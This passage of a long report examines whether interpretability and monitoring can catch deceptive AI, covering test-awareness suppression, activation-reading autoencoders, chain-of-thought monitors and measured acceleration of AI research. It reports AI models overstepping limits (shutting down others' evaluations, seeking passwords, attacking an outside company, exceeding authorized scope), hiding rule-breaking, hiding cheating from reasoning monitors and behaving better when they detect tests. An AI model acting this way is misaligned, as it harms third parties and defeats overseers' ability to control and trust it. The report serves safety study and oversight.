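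One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda also doubted that a part was safe just because researchers seemed to understand it, since features don't always mean what researchers think. The proposal would work in principle, but with explanations this incomplete, it doesn't show what developers can do in the next few years.

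Another commenter argued that the experiments underrate interpretability, because companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, while researchers do little to train their test models to hide things. The internals of a real model might therefore be a far more reliable guide to it than what it says. AuditBench is some evidence against this, because the tools that examine internals did worse on the models trained hardest not to confess. But that training was brief compared with a commercial model's.

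Tests that only observe a model's behavior have a growing problem too. Companies now use AI agents to invent situations that might tempt a model to misbehave, but *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that models often write that they suspect a test. The paper proposes making the situations more convincing by writing several versions of each step and having a copy of the model choose the most realistic one. This should help, although the copy can only reject versions that it recognizes as fake.

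Some critics went further than Nanda. Later that month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to explain AI models mechanism by mechanism is misguided. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, claimed that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. The auditing games mostly support that claim, but the DeepMind experiment is a counterexample. Its probe detected harmful requests nearly perfectly from a model's activations, using little compute.

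Nanda's team made a similar change. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety, find a measurable version of each on current models, and use the simplest method that worked. He cited Anthropic's research on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, where amplifying or suppressing a direction was more effective than more complicated techniques. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

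One argument for ambitious work is that pragmatic tools such as probes find only the problems their makers thought of, while a complete account of a model might reveal dangers that nobody had imagined. Amodei adds that companies can't use AI in some financial and safety-critical settings, because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. A probe that catches half of the problems would not be enough for those settings.

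Defenders can also argue that early failures are weak evidence about what is possible. Smith and colleagues admit that it is very hard to tell which faults of sparse autoencoders are permanent and which will be fixed, and they cite a newer design that had already reduced two of the known faults. The Jacobian lens, which appeared seven months after Nanda's talk, shows that basic research was still producing new ways to read a model. But it isn't yet a dependable auditing tool, because when Szablewski and colleagues tested it, its success also varied greatly with how the quirk had been planted.

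Both sides can use the failure that Karvonen and colleagues found to support their case. A pragmatist can treat it as another example of resource-intensive tools doing no better than reading the transcript. But the tools failed because they identified the right concepts without showing which caused which, and the ambitious programme aims to trace causes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain the answer, and that finding it may require studying the connections between a model's parts. Circuit tracing tries to do this. It gave no reliable benefit in *Pando*, but was tested there on only one kind of small and possibly damaged model. Nobody has yet reported testing it on the natural behaviours that the other tools failed to explain.

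## Use on frontier models: did safety findings change what was built or released?

Safety research steers AI only if its findings affect how models are trained, safeguarded or released. A company checking a new commercial model has no planted flaw to look for, but outsiders can still ask what the company found, how and when it found it, and whether it then changed any of these.

Anthropic has published the most about using interpretability this way, mainly in its system cards. The table also includes two cases from OpenAI, where the evidence came from other methods.

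| Case | Finding | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Some misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests | Interpretability | Anthropic released the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Faulty training data was behind replies in the wrong language | Interpretability, then a search of the data | Anthropic identified the likely cause |
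| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Some training tasks encouraged bad habits | Interpretability | Anthropic corrected some of the problems |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Early versions acted recklessly | Monitoring of staff use | Anthropic changed the training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model was very good at hacking | Capability tests | Anthropic withheld general release |
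| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Deception rose when researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests | Interpretability | Anthropic released the model with the question open |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | They had attacked Hugging Face | An investigation after the victim's disclosure | OpenAI paused some training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | Behavioural tests | OpenAI shelved the October release |

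### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

A model that detects a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that the model had detected a test, then ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so the original results had probably overstated how well the model behaved. The finding changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests, but the company still released the model.

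Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the procedure. Researchers write pairs of similar prompts, one about an agent that recognizes a test and the other about an agent that doesn't, and use the difference in the model's activations as the direction to suppress. They also try directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, to check whether interference of any kind makes the model behave worse.

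In an early version of Mythos Preview, suppression moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 without suppression. This is useful evidence that the model's good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising that it was being tested. But the researchers could suppress the direction only weakly, because stronger suppression made the model's answers worse, so some recognition of being tested may have remained.

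The result for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview card, was more worrying. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in its main behavioural audit mentioned a test, according to the technology site allthings.how, but suppressing the model's recognition of tests increased deception more than in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving the question.

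Interpretability research found a problem here that was barely visible in the model's output, yet the company released the model. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since there may still be little deception after a large increase from a low starting point. But a result like this is unlikely to stop a release unless the company has decided beforehand how large an increase would be unacceptable.

### Translating activations into English

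Researchers have to know which concept to look for before they can suppress it, but natural language autoencoders let them start without a particular question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built one from two modified copies of the model it wanted to study.

The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate rebuilding, and teaches the reconstructor to rebuild more accurately from the descriptions it gets. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip:

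$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activations, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average over many texts. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary English summaries of texts. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so it was probably relying on their ordinary meaning.

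Before the release of Opus 4.6, the tool helped researchers investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the user's message suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

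This success fits Karvonen and colleagues' suggestion that such tools work best when a concept is out of place, as Russian is in an English conversation.

The autoencoder also helped the researchers judge how serious a problem was. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the moment the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

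### How often Opus 4.6 recognized a test

The researchers next looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. If any description referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing recognition.

By this measure, the model recognized more than 5% of the tests as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, it never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of tests in only one evaluation, which tested whether it would resort to blackmail. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports recognition rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

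The tool flags a transcript if even one of 50 descriptions indicates recognition, so errors accumulate. If it wrongly reported recognition for one token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of all transcripts by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are rare. A second comparison, with 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, is less reassuring. The tool flagged two of them, both conversations about designing tests, and a third would have put the sessions above the 5% line too.

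Nobody can check directly whether a model recognizes a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect recognition. The measured rate rose when they amplified the model's direction for recognizing tests and fell when they suppressed it. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic also generally lowered the rate. For example, they turned a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with recognition, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognized a fifth of the tests. On the blackmail test, the tool found less recognition than the model had openly stated.

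The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description cited a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. The researchers could check these claims by reading the text, but they can't check claims about a model's plans that way. They don't know how often the tool is wrong about those plans, which is what a safety team most needs to know.

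The tool can also miss things. In a 2025 version of the auditing game, an AI investigator without access to the training data found the planted motive in 12–15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The tool read a layer just before the middle of the model. A version that read a layer two thirds of the way through produced no mention of the motive, though it did pick up some of the resulting odd behaviours. Anthropic read a layer at that same depth in its performance tests on Opus 4.6. The best layer may differ between models, but an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't easily tell which one to choose.

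The amount of compute the tool uses is another obstacle. Because it writes hundreds of tokens about each token it reads, the researchers consider it impractical to run it on whole transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and AI agents routinely produce longer ones. A company can use the tool to investigate a suspicious episode, but it needs a method that uses less compute to decide which episodes are suspicious.

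### What changed in Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders for this screening. It regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and measured the activity of features associated with deception, cheating and other concerns. When a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, another Claude model grouped the transcript with similar ones and removed the harmless cases, such as fiction about a deceitful character. People then read the most worrying groups.

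In one flagged training task, Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, which solved the task, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model considered doing this. If training rewarded the model for doing something it represented as wrong, the model might learn to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

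Anthropic wrote that it sometimes corrected training problems found in this way, but did not say which ones. This statement is the most direct evidence that interpretability has changed how a company built a frontier model. Anthropic also followed Amodei's advice and never trained the model on the readings.

Simpler methods found the worst problems. Because the new model was so capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first such review, before making the model available in the company's coding tools. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of checks, including tests that suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The team found no sign of a coherent hidden goal and recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

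The most concerning behaviour appeared afterwards. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it shut down every other user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Other early versions searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have. In rare cases, a version broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. It changed the training several times in response and judged the final model greatly improved.

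Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a day. According to the card, the model tried to hide that it had broken a rule in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, a review of 10,000 interactions would have at most about a 10% chance of including such an attempt, and reviewers would need roughly 69,000 for an even chance. Anthropic also found that its automated tests struggled to imitate the long working sessions in which the behaviour arose. A longer review would have made rare behaviour easier to catch, but imitating those sessions required better tests.

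Interpretability was more useful for explaining these incidents than for finding them. When an early version of the model broke a rule and hid it, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. This made an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. But the researchers had trouble using particular features to work out how training had produced such behaviour. In some cases, searching the training data for telltale commands and phrases worked better.

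Their experiments also showed that changing a model's internals can have unpredictable effects. In the earlier blackmail experiment, amplifying calm made Claude more likely to accept the loss of its abilities. In Mythos Preview, amplifying peaceful and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less before it acted. Adding calm to prevent blackmail might therefore make a model delete more files. Amplifying a feature for unsafe code, however, could make Mythos Preview refuse to continue.

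Anthropic's most important decision about Mythos Preview was not to release it generally. Its tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive work, although its own safety policy didn't require this. Anthropic did steer the release, at a real commercial cost, but it acted on the model's capabilities rather than on interpretability findings.

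### Later Claude models

In June 2026, four months after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability again indicated that the model recognized these actions as transgressions while it took them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the company's overall rating of alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked outside targets during cybersecurity evaluations. Years of evidence about hidden deception had not raised the rating. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

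Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Because it was also good at hacking, the company temporarily set its filters to block more requests, including some harmless ones. Behavioural and capability tests thus affected the model's safeguards but not whether Anthropic released it.

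The rating stayed the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November (Exame, *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes". The company collects a great deal of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, he asked what result would have been high enough to cross it. The same question applies to deception, where a threshold would be even harder to define.

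### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI has relied less on activations and more on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Anyone can read this text, and a second model can monitor it using little compute. In March 2025 OpenAI's researchers reported that a model monitoring an agent's reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks much more often than a model given only the agent's actions. The agent sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was going to fool the tests.

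This kind of monitoring can measure whether a change in training has worked. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. A monitor that read its reasoning then found signs of deception in about 2% of responses to typical user requests, compared with almost 5% for an earlier model, o3. This case links a finding to a better model more clearly than most of Anthropic's interpretability cases do.

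The same research from March 2025 showed how easily developers could lose this source of evidence. When the researchers penalized the agent for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They advised developers not to train models' reasoning to look innocent, for much the same reason that Amodei advised against training on a scanner's readings.

OpenAI has since said that its September 2026 flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has a less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors. A monitor reading that chain of thought is therefore less likely to notice misbehaviour. Anthropic's models show signs of a similar change. Anthropic described Mythos 5's reasoning as denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Mythos Preview could also do more reasoning in its activations before writing anything, which made it more plausible that it could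 plan something without the plan ever appearing in the text.

For a time, the chain of thought supplied much of the evidence that Amodei hoped to get from activations, and for far less money, which made interpretability look less necessary. If reasoning text keeps getting less informative, developers will sooner need tools that read activations, and those tools will have to work on models in which more of the important reasoning is missing from the text.

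Google DeepMind has taken a third approach, using probes in public versions of Gemini to help detect attempted misuse such as cyberattacks. Its researchers reported in January 2026 that their work on probes had led to this deployment. The probes need little enough computing power to run on ordinary traffic, and a slower, more accurate model checks doubtful cases. This is a clear example of a method from interpretability research becoming a safeguard in a commercial product. But the probes are used to detect misuse by users, whose requests the company can collect and label, and this doesn't show that a probe could catch a dishonest model.

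### What the checks missed at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

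OpenAI's main safeguard was to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. The test was designed to measure the agents' hacking skill, and about 700 of them joined the attack on a real victim. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

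The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place, the company concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents' messages and reasoning were informative once investigators read them, but the immediate failure was that nobody had done so in time.

Better interpretability might have raised an alarm earlier. In April, Anthropic had reported that a feature for strategic manipulation became active when Mythos Preview searched a computer for the criteria by which it would be graded, a focus on grading much like the one METR described. A monitor for such features could in principle have flagged some of OpenAI's agents. But an alarm is useful only if someone is watching for it and has the authority to stop the test. Stronger isolation would have prevented the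 attack even if no one could interpret the agents' activations.

The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training. It also gave developers a specific danger to test for: an agent that pursues its assigned task by exceeding what its operators authorized.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized. For example, an agent with permission to examine one company's network might also examine a supplier's network.

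Of the cases here, this is the strongest example of an alignment finding changing a release. OpenAI discovered the problem before customers had the model, and it gave up a flagship product during intense competition. Its testers only needed to give the model a limit and see whether the model exceeded it, so they didn't need to know which features were active or whether the model had a hidden motive.

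A behavioural test can catch problems that appear while testers are watching, but a model that detected the test and stayed within its limits until release would pass. Evidence about whether a model can detect tests is therefore useful even when behaviour decides the outcome. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, OpenAI would have had to ask how much the result depended on the model detecting that it was being tested.

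Shelving the release didn't remove the risks of using the model inside OpenAI. Anthropic's 24-hour review was meant to catch risks of this kind.

### Relying on developers' own accounts

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from companies with a commercial interest in how the public sees their models. They choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data, in some cases on American government sites. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but withheld some details and the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to protect them. Those are good reasons, but without the missing information outsiders can't check the claim.

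Companies do publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic disclosed that its safety review had missed the worst behaviour of its most capable model, and the disclosure is fairly credible because the company had little to gain from it. Anthropic's interpretation of an incident deserves more caution. In a letter to Congress, it said that Claude's hacking of outside targets was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts Nathan Calvin's criticism of the letter, which Anthropic later walked back.

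Models from the same family often help check a new model. Claude models sorted the suspicious transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and graded many of the tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for using Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the tools that would evaluate it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that when evaluators come largely from one family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

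A safety review by a related model can still include unwelcome findings. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the Opus 4.7 alignment assessment, the review noted that the assessment team had worked under time pressure and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Outside reviewers are better placed to disagree. METR, for example, questioned the methods behind Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, though it agreed that the risk was low.

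Even if AI companies were completely honest, it would be unclear how much harm these methods have prevented. When Anthropic corrects a faulty training task, nobody sees the model that the uncorrected task would have produced. Training a second model without the correction would show the difference, but it would be very expensive at the frontier and might create the problem the correction was meant to prevent. Failures are easier to count because they have victims, and some, like the attack on Hugging Face, are on the public record.

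Counting successful reviews doesn't solve this problem, because a pass rate is little evidence of how well a review works, just as it is for a scanner. In the first published result of Anthropic's 24-hour review, the model passed, but its worst behaviour appeared only after staff began to use it.

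## Measurements of pace: capabilities against safety research

Whether a 24-hour review is long enough depends partly on how much each new model differs from the last. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Nobody has measured safety research in the same way, so estimates of its pace rely on head counts, publication dates and occasional goals with deadlines.

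### Two years of progress in one

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI.

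Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, places models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability *c* and the benchmark's difficulty *d*:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty gets half the questions right, and *s* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, researchers can estimate all these numbers together. Progress is then the number of points a company's best models gain each year.

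METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, they gain in one year roughly what used to take two.

That interval doesn't cover every way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be misleading.

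The result also depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

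METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project held this view, but they disagreed about how to read the evidence.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on this point from the public version.

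Outsiders had found other explanations more plausible. After Mythos appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have built a model about five times larger, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. That would bring progress forward once without speeding up later progress. Todd doubted that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's researchers enough to matter. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because it could examine the company's compute figures and three later models, but readers can't repeat the analysis.

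Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. She works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted report. She treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more out of each chip. Their growth rates therefore add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate *g*<sub>C</sub>, and multipliers used to grow at *g*<sub>M</sub>, a doubling of overall progress requires multipliers to grow *x* times as fast as before:

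$$2\,(g_M+g_C)=x\,g_M+g_C\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=2+\frac{g_C}{g_M}$$

*x* is 3 if compute and multipliers used to contribute equally, or 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as multipliers. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of that. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work. They would need to do still more to keep up the new pace, because they would use up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times as much work. She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside.

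The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. If compute and multipliers contribute equally, METR's low estimate of 1.3 would require about 2.6 times as much work, and its high estimate of 3 would require 25 times as much. Neither figure allows for harder ideas.

Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In discussing its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) also warned that people struggle to answer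 complex quantitative questions accurately. The polls therefore add little support to Cotra's estimate.

For now, AI mostly helps people do the research. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of speed, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more. METR also saw no clear shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

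### What could be wrong with the estimate

The redactions are the most serious limitation. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and say which conclusions depended on the missing material, and it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

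That is a reasonable defence if the causes are easy to copy, but Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to keep them secret. As a result, readers have fairly good evidence that the company has sped up, but much less evidence of why.

METR lists reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like acceleration. The estimate might instead be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

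The bias towards checkable tasks is only partly reassuring for safety, because AI could improve faster at some dangerous tasks than at the research meant to control them. Hacking is checkable, since the attacker either gets into the computer or doesn't, but there is no such test for whether a model is secretly deceptive.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower, though not by much.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration |
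|---|---|---|
| August | Public version of Anthropic's Risk Report | AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The August entries come from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Brinsa adds that, according to the private report, it was plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The September figure is Mowshowitz's reading of the card.

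The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

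McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Part of the answer came sooner, in the documents for the company's stock market flotation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated there on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. Between August and November, Anthropic went from denying that it had reached a doubling to planning for one.

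### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are a longer series and cover many companies. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. This means the doubling time fell from seven or eight months to about three and a half.

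This is also roughly a twofold acceleration, but it began in 2024, well before the change METR found at Anthropic, so the series can't confirm that a further acceleration started in October 2025. The analysis attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful results. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets.

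By then the test had become too easy to show whether the prediction was right. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its set of tasks as nearly saturated, and by May METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Understanding AI explains that METR can't put an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. An apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to verify, so the series has the same bias as the index and can't correct for it.

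Both series support the claim that capabilities grew faster in 2026 than in 2023. The evidence for a recent doubling is good for one company but weaker for the industry, where METR's own figure was 1.4.

### How much safety research there is

Anthropic gave the most recent staffing figure at the end of November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, many from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

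In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy. More than 100 people is at least a sixth of his technical total. The comparison is loose, because the group includes security engineers, whom he might not have counted, and any such count depends on who is considered a safety worker. But it suggests that a leading company can expand safety work faster by reassigning experienced staff than the field has grown by recruiting new people.

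McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety researchers had grown by about 21% a year, a rate that doubles the number in a little over three and a half years. If each researcher had kept working at the same speed, the field would have produced only about a fifth more in the year in which Anthropic doubled its rate of progress. AI tools also speed up safety researchers, perhaps as much as they speed up anyone else, so a fifth is a lower bound on the increase.

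Measured by paper counts, AI safety is also a small field that is growing quickly. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that AI safety made up about 2% of AI research articles. The number of safety articles rose 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about a third each year. These figures are old and undercount work at companies, which often appears only in system cards.

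Safety spending is harder to add up because companies rarely publish it. Outside funding is modest. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then one of the field's largest funders, offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. That July the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment. Together, the two funds came to less than the cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put at more than $100 million.

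In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Steering AI by shifting resources towards safety requires commitments that outsiders can check, and OpenAI published no accounts of this one.

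### From first publication to use

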